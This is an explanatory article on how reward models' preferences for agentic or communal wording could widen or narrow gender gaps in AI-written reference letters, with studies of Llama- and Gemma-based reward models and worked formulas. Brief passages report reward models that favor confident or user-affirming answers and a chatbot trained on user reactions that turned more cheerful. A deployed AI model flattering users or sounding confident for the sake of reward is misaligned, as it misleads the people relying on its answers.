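# Gendered consequences of reward models that favor agentic or communal language

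## Agency, communion and reward models: the background

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots to give higher-scoring answers more often. People ask chatbots for reference letters, performance reviews and job advertisements. If a reward model scores some ways of praising a person higher than others, a chatbot trained with it can favor the same kinds of praise in these documents, which may affect men and women differently.

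A writing assistant could end a reference letter with "She is a natural leader" or "She is a joy to work with." Psychologists would call the first sentence agentic, because it describes the applicant's own ability and drive, and the second communal, because it describes her relations with other people. If the reward model scores "natural leader" higher, an applicant for a post as head of department probably benefits, while an applicant for a job in patient care may lose out. The psychologist Alice Eagly told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that jobs increasingly reward social skills, which gives women an advantage because people see them as more communal. She also said that most leadership roles call for more agency than communion, which puts women at a disadvantage because people see them as less ambitious and decisive. The effect of the reward model also depends heavily on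 whether it scores "natural leader" higher in every letter or only in letters about men.

Researchers have separately tested the steps between a reward score and a hiring decision, but no published study seems to follow one preference through all of them. Psychologists have studied the people at either end of this process, those who write about men and women and those who read the descriptions. Their research explains why one might expect a preference for one kind of praise to affect men and women differently, though it is not evidence about any AI system.

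### Agency and communion

The American psychologist David Bakan introduced the terms "agency" and "communion" in *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966). He used "agency" to mean an organism's existence as an individual, and "communion" to mean its participation in some larger whole. He associated agency with self-assertion and the urge to master, but also with isolation and alienation. He associated communion with openness, contact and cooperation without a contract. Other researchers used other names for much the same distinction, such as instrumentality and expressiveness, or task and social orientation. Social psychologists now often call agency and communion the "Big Two."

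In current use, agency is the pursuit of individual goals (achievement, ability, independence, leadership) and communion is the forming and keeping of relationships (warmth, care, cooperation, friendship). In *Navigating the Social World*, Abele, Ellemers and colleagues brought together the proponents of five competing models of how people judge each other. The proponents agreed on two dimensions of roughly this kind, "getting ahead" and "getting along." The facets of getting ahead are ability and assertiveness, and those of getting along are friendliness and morality.

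In research that Abele and colleagues review, a favorable overall view of another person correlates more strongly with morality than with friendliness, and more strongly with ability than with assertiveness. "A joy to work with" praises friendliness, and "natural leader" mostly suggests assertiveness, so both sample sentences emphasize the facet with the weaker correlation. A letter that called the applicant honest and highly skilled would have the same balance of communion and agency and might help her more.

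Martin and Slepian (2017) argue that "masculine" and "feminine" are one set of labels for the Big Two, agency and communion, and the set that lay people happen to use. They point out that people readily assign a gender to numbers, animal species and sounds. Neither dimension simply means men or women, and if Martin and Slepian are right, wording can carry a gender even when it doesn't describe a particular person, as in a job advertisement.

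### Social role theory

The most influential explanation of why people expect agency from men and communion from women is social role theory, which holds that people infer character from work. Someone who mostly sees women looking after children will conclude that women are warm, giving little weight to the fact that the task requires warmth from anyone who does it. *Social Role Theory of Sex Differences and Similarities* reports Wendy Wood and Eagly's view that the division of labor itself arose from physical differences, chiefly women's capacity to bear and nurse children and men's size and strength, in interaction with the local economy and ecology.

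Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, put the theory to an experimental test. They gave 240 people at Purdue University a one-line description of an average man or woman. Some descriptions said that the person had a full-time job, some said that the person cared for a home and children, and the rest said nothing about occupation. Each participant rated one such person on five-point scales, with these average results:

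| Person described | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, no occupation given | 3.81 | 3.00 |
| Man, no occupation given | 3.03 | 3.46 |
| Woman, homemaker | 4.22 | 3.02 |
| Man, homemaker | 4.11 | 2.90 |
| Woman, employed | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| Man, employed | 3.39 | 3.40 |

Participants applied the familiar gender stereotype when they were not told a person's occupation, but it nearly disappeared when they were. They saw homemakers of either sex as similar to the stereotypical woman and employees of either sex as broadly similar to the stereotypical man, except that they saw employed women as more agentic than employed men. Eagly and Steffen ran two further experiments to explain this exception. The belief that women have more choice about whether to take a job explained it reasonably well, but the double burden of job and family did not.

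They also tested a rival theory, that women seem communal because they hold junior positions, and found little support for it. Participants rated people with high-status job titles as more agentic than people with low-status ones, but not as less communal. They also rated women as slightly more agentic than men, even though they guessed that the women earned less.

In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin found more communal wording in real letters about women than in those about men. The 1984 ratings would suggest little difference between letters about men and women in the same job, since a reference letter describes someone with an occupation, or at least a course of study. To reconcile the two results, Madera and colleagues suggest that a writer may think a man and a woman equally kind but feel more comfortable saying so about the woman. Stereotypes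 include beliefs about how women ought to behave as well as how they do behave, and women who depart from them can face penalties.

### What has changed since 1946

If stereotypes follow roles, they should have changed as women entered paid work and began earning more university degrees than men. Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, using 16 nationally representative American polls of 30,093 respondents in total, conducted from 1946 to 2018. The polls asked whether a trait was truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. The main measure is the percentage who chose women among respondents who did not answer "equal", so 50% means an even split.

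Among respondents who saw a difference in communion, 54% chose women as the more communal sex in 1946, 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. On agency, an average of 32% chose women, a clear lean toward men, with no significant trend. The researchers treated competence separately from agency. Among those who saw a difference in intelligence, 34% chose women in 1946 and 65% in 2018. Most people no longer see a difference. Eagly reports on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that 86% of respondents in 2018 called the sexes equally intelligent.

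The rise in communion is no longer statistically significant when Eagly and colleagues control for polling method, which moved over the decades from face-to-face interviews to the telephone and then to online panels. The trend in competence holds under that control and three other checks. The 1946 poll asked about handling people well, being polite and being unselfish, while the 2018 poll asked about being affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional, so some of the difference between 54% and 97% may come from the choice of traits. The polls do firmly support the conclusion that seven decades of change in women's work did not erode either the communal stereotype of women or the agentic stereotype of men.

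The pattern also holds outside the United States. Christa Nater of the University of Bern led a study of polls from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* reports that most respondents in every nation called men the more agentic sex and women the more communal one. The belief that women are more communal was more common where women worked disproportionately in care and service jobs, as social role theory predicts. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that people ascribed more communion to women, but no more agency, where women held more political power. The researchers think this is probably because women in government tend to run agencies for families and children, while men run finance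 and defense. These correlations between countries fit the theory but do not prove that roles cause the beliefs.

### How a reward model learns, and what its scores do

Training a reward model starts with preference data. An annotator, either a person or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Suppose the prompt *x* is "Write a sentence for a reference letter for Maria Reyes, who manages a laboratory," and the annotator prefers answer *A*, "She is a natural leader," to answer *B*, "She is a joy to work with."

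The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of *A* beating *B* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

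The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the untrained model gives *A* a score of 1.2 and *B* a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted chance of *A* winning is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Had the annotator preferred *B*, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have adjusted the scores much more, moving them toward each other.

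This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred *A*. It could be because leadership suits a laboratory manager, because "a joy to work with" is a cliché, or because *A* is shorter, but the reward model receives the same signal in each case. If agentic sentences win often enough, whatever the reasons, agentic wording itself can come to raise the score.

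Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, its base model, which influences the reward model along with the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with different base models rank agentic and communal words differently even after identical training.

The finished reward model then trains the policy, the language model that writes the text. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Christian and colleagues give the result that this procedure approximates. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gave to answer *y* before the training, its probability afterwards is

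$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. For any two answers $Z_x$ cancels out, which leaves a simple rule: the new odds of *A* over *B* are the old odds multiplied by $e^{\beta(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}$.

If only the two sentences are possible and the policy at first writes "natural leader" 30% of the time, the scores above raise that share to 49% with β at 1 and to 83% with β at 3. A modest difference in score can therefore greatly change what people read, depending on β, a setting that has nothing to do with gender. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The reward is then implicit in the change from the old probabilities to the new ones, and a leaning in the preference data can still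 reach the policy.

### Measuring agentic and communal language

The oldest method is to count words. A researcher makes separate lists of agentic and communal words, and a program calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list. Madera and colleagues used agentic adjectives such as *ambitious*, *confident*, *independent* and *outspoken*, and communal ones such as *kind*, *helpful*, *warm* and *tactful*. Studies of job advertisements use similar lists of words classed as masculine or feminine. *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019) developed general-purpose lists for agency and communion over four studies and validated them against older word categories and measures of similarity in meaning. Christian and colleagues took the 263 words for their tests of reward models from these dictionaries.

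Word lists are easy to apply and check, but they count only a few words in each text. In the letters that Madera and colleagues studied, communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the words and agentic adjectives 0.81%, or about three of each in a 400-word letter. Broader categories catch more words but are less precise. The study's wider index of social words, for example, includes *him*, *her* and *they*.

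The lists also group together traits that Americans associate differently with men and women. Christian and colleagues cite "skills" and "capability" as examples of agency words. In the polls, those would be closer to competence, where most Americans now see no difference between the sexes, than to ambition or aggressiveness, which they still ascribe to men. A reward model that favors *capable* and one that favors *dominant* could earn the same agency score, though the two preferences would have quite different implications for women.

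Odds ratios use the same kind of count to compare two groups of texts. Suppose *leader* occurs 40 times in 20,000 words of letters about men and 25 times in 20,000 words of letters about women. The odds of the word are 40 to 19,960 in the first group and 25 to 19,975 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the word is more common in the letters about men, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in the letters about women. The method can find revealing words that a prepared list would miss. It is unreliable for rare words, because two occurrences against one already give a ratio of about 2.

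Sentence classifiers are meant to capture meaning. To train one, Wan and Chang built the Language Agency Classification dataset in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrite sentences from biographies, producing an agentic and a communal version of each. Two native English speakers labeled the results, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, which left 3,724 sentences. They trained a version of BERT, a small language model well suited to sorting text, on these sentences, and it classified 91.69% of the test sentences correctly. Word matching got 46.65% right, worse than a coin toss, presumably because so many sentences contain no word from either list.

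That comparison somewhat overstates how well the classifier performs. One model wrote both the training and test sentences, deliberately using two styles, and real letters are less clear-cut. The dataset also has only two labels, so the classifier must label even a sentence like "I have known her for three years" as agentic or communal.

A short invented letter shows how much the methods can differ. The middle column lists words from the letter that are among the adjectives Madera and colleagues print. The labels on the right are a human judgment based on Wan and Chang's definitions. Agentic language covers assertive speech, influencing others and initiating tasks, while communal language covers care, assistance and maintaining relationships.

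| Sentence | Listed words | Judgment of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Reyes ran our trial from the first grant application to the final report. | none | agentic |
| She persuaded two hospitals to join after both had refused. | none | agentic |
| Her warm manner won over a hostile ethics board. | *warm* (communal) | agentic |
| She sat with new students for hours over their first analyses. | none | communal |
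| She is kind and helpful. | *kind*, *helpful* (communal) | communal |
| I am confident that she will do well. | *confident* (agentic) | neither |

This letter is communal by word list, with three communal words and one agentic word, and the agentic word describes the letter's writer. But it is mostly agentic when counted by sentence, because three of the five sentences that fit either label (60%) are agentic. The best evidence of Dr Reyes's drive is in the verbs *ran* and *persuaded*, which a list of adjectives misses. The third sentence contains a communal word but is about getting one's way, and readers could reasonably disagree about its label.

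The agency gap is calculated from sentence labels. It is the share of agentic sentences in texts about men minus the share in texts about women. For example, if 80% of the sentences in an assistant's letter for a man were agentic, compared with 60% in its letter for a female colleague, the gap would be 20 percentage points. A positive gap means more agentic language for men.

Wan and Chang report a related figure, the "ratio gap", which is easy to confuse with the agency gap. It is the agentic share minus the communal share within one group. For the man that is 80 minus 20, or 60 points, and for Dr Reyes it is 60 minus 40, or 20 points. The difference between the two is 40 points, twice the agency gap, because every sentence gets one of two labels. Their main measure of bias is the variance of these ratio gaps across groups. A variance has no sign, so a high value doesn't show whether the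 language is more agentic for men or for women.

Differences in method also limit how far findings about reward models apply to finished letters. Christian and colleagues scored single words as answers to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever, while audits of letters mostly score sentences. A reward model that ranks "success" near the top might not score the sentence about the two hospitals any higher, because that sentence describes a success without using the word.

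## Which words reward models prefer, and where the preference comes from

The best evidence on whether reward models favor agentic or communal language comes from one-word answers. A language model builds all its text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other symbols). A computer can score that whole vocabulary in a reasonable time, but it can't score every possible reference letter. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, borrowed the idea of scoring every token from a programmer who had shown that one can test a mathematical function on all four billion inputs it accepts.

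### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Exhaustive token search, as the method is now called, has four steps:

1. Choose a question that invites a short answer and a value judgment, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Attach a single token as the complete answer, and run question and answer through the reward model to get a score.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.
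4. Sort the tokens by score.

The result is a complete ranking that, unlike a sample of a chatbot's answers, doesn't depend on chance. Much of the ranking is junk, such as fragments of computer code. The top matters most because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers.

Two small reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked words quite differently. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity", several more spellings of "love", and then "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored three spellings of "freedom" highest, narrowly ahead of "LOVE", and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. Christian and colleagues interpreted the Llama-based ranking as more individualistic and the Gemma-based one as more interdependent.

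Across all ten reward models in the 2025 study, base model alone accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differed. When the researchers entered base model, developer, size and position on a public leaderboard into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explanatory power, and the effect of base model was not statistically significant. But leaderboard position is hard to separate from base model here, because three of the four Gemma-based models placed higher on it than every Llama-based one. A stepwise version of the regression kept both base model and leaderboard position.

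### Llama and Gemma compared

Christian and colleagues turned this observation into a test of agency and communion in a study they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They used the same ten reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. All ten rank high on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

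The researchers wrote 54 prompts. In half of them, they asked for the "greatest", "best" or "most good" thing, either "ever", "in the world" or "of all time", and requested a single word in one of three ways, giving 27 combinations. In the other half, they asked for the worst thing in the same 27 combinations. For each model and prompt, they ranked nouns from the Big Two dictionary by score and took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

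On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" and "friends" higher. Christian and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43 for these differences, meaning the two averages lie about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both distributions are bell-shaped, they overlap a lot, and a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

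On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This reversal suggests that the preferences reflect values more than word frequency. In the 2025 study, more frequent words did tend to earn higher scores on both positive and negative prompts, but models that merely favored common words would rank the same words higher whatever the prompt. Llama-based models did something like this with words about authority, which they ranked higher on both kinds of prompt.

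The researchers also counted the agentic and communal words among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens, using only tokens that both vocabularies contain:

| Average over the reward models in each family | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communal words in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agentic words in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Average place of the communal words | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Average place of the agentic words | none in the top ten | 6.67 |

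The "agency preference" of Llama-based models is therefore only relative to Gemma-based ones. In both families, communal words outnumber agentic words at the top of the rankings and also rank higher. A developer who replaced a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one would get a less communal scorer, but on this evidence it would not put agency above communion.

Another part of the 2025 study supports this. Christian and colleagues had the ten models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked against each other. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, and at least three of these must be Llama-based, since two of the four Gemma-based models put something else first. The website's visitors put "Universe" first. They were volunteers and hardly a representative sample, but their votes suggest that the models' high ranking of love does not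 simply copy what people say they value.

The comparison of the two families has some weaknesses. The 54 prompts all reword two questions, so the result holds across phrasings but may not hold for other subjects. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, so size could explain part of the difference. Two of those three large models are also successive versions of the same product. To rule out these explanations, the researchers examined the base models directly and then trained their own reward models.

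### Tracing the difference to the base models

Developers typically build a reward model by replacing a base model's last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with a layer that gives a single number. The other layers start out with what they learned in pretraining. If the base model already gave "freedom" a high probability as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, the reward model may start out with some of that preference.

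Christian and colleagues tested this by measuring the probabilities that two small base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, give to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the 54 prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the pattern again reversed for the negative prompts. The researchers found this difference in both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which the companies had trained to act as assistants. The difference therefore existed before anyone had trained these models on preferences between answers.

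Their next step was to express the whole difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for the trained policy in the previous section gives the new probabilities when one knows the old ones and the reward. One can also solve it for the reward:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are any two language models, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Training the first model on this implicit reward would turn it into the second. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, the words with the highest implicit reward are the ones training would have to encourage to make Gemma answer like Llama.

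The raw log ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Llama gives some scrap of code a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion. The log ratio is 6.9, far more than the 1.1 for a word to which Llama gives 30% and Gemma 10%, although neither model would ever write the scrap of code. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, *p* for the first model and *q* for the second:

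$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

This mixture-weighted log ratio is 0.22 for the word in the example and nearly zero for the code fragment. To check that the measure detects real differences in values, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. All ten words ranked at the top.

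Applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the measure ranked 85,517 shared tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt. "Freedom" came first, at 0.50, and "Love" came second to last, at −0.39, above only the asterisks used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with the size of either model, so the difference between the families is not limited to small models.

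"Freedom" and "Love" account for most of the contrast. "Discovery" scores only 0.02 in Llama's favor, while "Friend", a communal word, scores 0.06 in the same direction. The implicit reward clearly shows that Llama produces "Freedom" where Gemma produces "Love", but it is weaker evidence of a general leaning toward agentic vocabulary. The median ranks of many words measure that better.

The base model can influence a chatbot twice, through the policy and through the reward model. Suppose a policy writes an agentic sentence rather than a communal one with odds of 2 to 1, and β is 1. A reward model that scores the agentic sentence 0.5 higher than the communal one raises the odds to 3.3 to 1, and one that scores it 0.5 lower reduces them to 1.2 to 1. A developer who builds both models on the same family may therefore strengthen a leaning that a different reward model would have weakened. Christian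 and colleagues expect their findings to show up in finished chatbots' behavior, but they didn't train a policy to test this.

### What preference data changes

Existing reward models differ in more than their base model, so comparing them can't isolate the base model's effect. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama 3.2 3B and the other on Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They trained each pair on one of two preference datasets with no comparisons in common: Skywork, which has about 77,000 comparisons, or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the larger Unified Feedback. After every thousand training steps, they saved a copy of each model and ran the exhaustive search on it.

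In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next few as each model moved toward the other, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agentic words such as "choice" and lowered communal ones such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". Preference data evidently has its own leaning, somewhere between those of the two starting models, and doesn't just erase theirs.

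The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. The Skywork collection, which its makers used for several of the public reward models in the study, has fewer.

More data did not help in every case. Another group had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 pairs, and the two still differed strikingly. The group's method keeps the base model's original last layer and penalizes changes that would damage its ability to write text. This penalty could well preserve the base model's leanings too, so the case is better evidence about the training method than about the quantity of data. No one has yet trained the same models with and without the penalty.

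The third base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. Reward models built on it leaned even further toward communion than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow over 106,000 pairs of Skywork training data, and may have widened. About 100,000 pairs was therefore enough for two of the base models, but it is not a general threshold.

A single communion score may convey little, because a reward model can rank the dictionary's communal words high on average while its highest-scoring answers have little to do with affection. At the end of training, Qwen's highest-scoring tokens included "Create", "Learning", "help" and a fragment of "merchantability", a word familiar from software licenses, but not "love" or "harmony".

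Reward models may also learn something from preference data that the annotators didn't intend. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small Llama-based reward model on 25 overlapping samples from each of two datasets of human preferences. They compared how well it predicted choices that were in its training data with how well it predicted choices that were not. In the dataset with answers from 21 different chatbots, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which chatbot had written each answer. People preferred some chatbots' answers, and the reward model had learned to recognize those chatbots' style.

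Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features, including emotion and politeness but not agency or communion. Still, if the most popular chatbot writes warmly, a reward model may learn to score warm wording higher even where people preferred the answer because it was correct.

### From single words to sentences about people

Many of the words on which Llama and Gemma differ name things people value in life, such as freedom, rather than personal qualities that a recommendation letter would praise. The ranking also reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best, so the scores depend on context, and a request for a letter is very different from either question.

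There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond nouns. Christian and colleagues saw the same tendencies when they reanalyzed the 2025 data, which include the adjectives and verbs that letters rely on. The data covered only two prompts, which they considered too few for a statistical test.

They also cite the 2025 study's search for longer answers as preliminary support. Searching every combination of even a few tokens is impossible, so Christian and colleagues adapted a method for hacking chatbots, which starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that raises the score. For "What is the best thing ever?" one search produced an ungrammatical string containing "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" These searches began with a Gemma-based reward model, which one would expect to favor love. They didn't test whether a Llama-based model gives different results, so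 they support at most the communal half of the finding.

Researchers have also tested complete, readable answers, but for related qualities such as warmth and confidence. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer questions such as whether family is important, then rewrite each answer in 16 styles that varied in warmth, confidence, length and reading difficulty. They tested six models on pairs of these answers, including two trained reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. When given no information about a user's tastes, the models tended to prefer long and confident answers. However, "warm" and "confident" here describe the chatbot's tone toward the user, which can differ from the traits it attributes to someone. For example, a chatbot can warmly describe Dr Reyes's leadership or state with full confidence that she is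 kind.

No published study seems to have repeated the agency and communion test on sentences about people, or on newer base models. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024, but the results are not obsolete, because developers still use older base models. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, the top model on the updated RewardBench 2 was a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1. Skywork used the same procedure to train related models built on Qwen3, so the comparison between base models would be easy to repeat on them.

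The prompts also mention no man or woman, so they can reveal a uniform preference, one that is the same whoever the text describes, but not a gender-dependent one. Detecting a gender-dependent preference requires a different kind of evidence. For example, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that leading reward models score stereotypical sentences about gender higher than sentences that go against the stereotype.

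### The reward models of leading laboratories

The companies whose chatbots write most machine-written letters do not release their reward models, so outsiders can't search them exhaustively. The closest substitute is a study OpenAI published of its own reward model, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write grading instructions in plain English. Another model used these instructions to grade pairs of answers, and the first model received more reward the more closely the grades matched the reward model's preferences.

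One of the two reward models had learned from the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its instructions favor answers that match the user's tone, affirm the user's feelings and use "warm or confident language." The other had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies, and its instructions stress accuracy and brevity and warn against validating the user too much. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their tastes may not explain the whole difference.

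The phrase "warm or confident" includes both a communal quality and an agentic one, so it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's reward model leans either way. The phrase again concerns the chatbot's manner. Grading by such instructions matched the first reward model's choices only about 76% of the time, so the instructions could easily omit a slight preference for one kind of praise in reference letters.

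Sodhi and colleagues also note that reward models of this kind learn from millions of human judgments, many times more than any reward model in the Oxford experiments. If more data has the same effect as it did for Llama and Gemma, the base model should influence such a reward model less and the annotators should influence it more. The contrast between ordinary users and experts would then be a better guide to its preferences than the contrast between "freedom" and "love". But this extrapolates from models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the result for Qwen is a reason for caution.

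### Other preferences that can look like this one

A reward model could score "natural leader" above "a joy to work with" for reasons unrelated to agency. The most likely reason is a preference for certainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some quiz answers. All five reward models scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. Agentic sentences tend to be assertive, so a reward model that only penalized hedging could seem to favor agentic language, and training with it might produce more of that language.

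A reward model's preference about length can favor either agentic or communal language. Older reward models often favor long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalize wordy answers, probably because their developers overcorrected. "She persuaded two hospitals to join after both had refused" takes ten words to show Dr Reyes's drive, while "She is kind and helpful" takes five. A model that penalizes length would favor the communal sentence here, and one that rewards length would do the opposite.

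*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will react to an answer with "Love", and a chatbot trained with it. The paper reports that the chatbot became more positive in tone and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers changed by no more than 2%. A cheerful tone can accompany either communal or agentic language. In a reference letter, such a chatbot might write "She is a joy to work with!", but it might equally write "She is a brilliant leader!"

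To separate a preference for agency or communion from preferences for length, certainty or enthusiasm, a researcher would have to compare sentences about the same person that match in all three, such as "She always takes charge of a project" and "She always takes care of a colleague." Both have seven words, and neither contains a hedge. The difference between their scores, averaged over many such pairs and several kinds of job, would measure the preference for agency or communion that one-word tests can only suggest.

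## How a preference for wording can widen or narrow the gap between men and women

Suppose a researcher ran that comparison and found that a reward model scores "takes care of a colleague" above "takes charge of a project" by the same amount for men and women. The preference could still benefit one gender more, because it acts on text that already differs by gender, either the sentences a chatbot tends to write or the letters people have sent in. It can widen a gap between men and women in one setting and narrow it in another.

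### From a reward to the odds of an agentic sentence

The formula for the trained policy solves a trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the starting point. For a prompt *x*, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as it moves away from $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of which policy is best. One adds a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, then sets the derivative for each answer's probability to zero:

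$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the new probability gives the formula, with ∝ ("is proportional to") in place of the factor $1/Z_x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

The exponential is the weight that training gives each answer. Many papers, including *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), use β for the strength of the penalty, so β divides the reward instead of multiplying it.

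Now sort the sentences a chatbot might write about someone into agentic and communal ones, and let *p* be the agentic share before training. If $M_A$ is the average weight of the agentic sentences and $M_C$ that of the communal ones, the two kinds end up in the proportion $pM_A$ to $(1-p)M_C$. The new share *p′* therefore satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad k = \frac{M_A}{M_C}$$

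In the simplest case, all agentic sentences have one score and all communal sentences have another, lower by *d*. Then $k = e^{\beta d}$.

The examples below use a fourfold preference, which is less extreme than it sounds. With β at 1, it requires a score difference of 1.39, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that annotators choose the favored kind of sentence 80% of the time. With β at 10, it requires a difference of only 0.14, which means that they choose it 53.5% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar calculation for annotators who work under stress. A shift in their choices from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the score difference, but the effect on a real chatbot would have to be measured.

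### A preference that is the same for everyone

Take an invented chatbot whose sentences are 90% agentic in letters about men and 85% agentic in letters about women. A uniform preference multiplies both odds by the same *k*:

| Uniform preference | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Agency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 points |
| Fourfold for agentic wording | 97.3% | 95.8% | 1.5 points |
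| Fourfold for communal wording | 69.2% | 58.6% | 10.6 points |
| Sevenfold for communal wording | 56.3% | 44.7% | 11.5 points |
| Fiftyfold for communal wording | 15.3% | 10.2% | 5.1 points |

A reward model that ignores gender can thus double the agency gap or cut it by more than two thirds. The ratio of the men's odds to the women's is 1.59 in every row, and its logarithm, the log-odds gap, stays at 0.46, because training adds the same number, log *k*, to the log-odds for both men and women.

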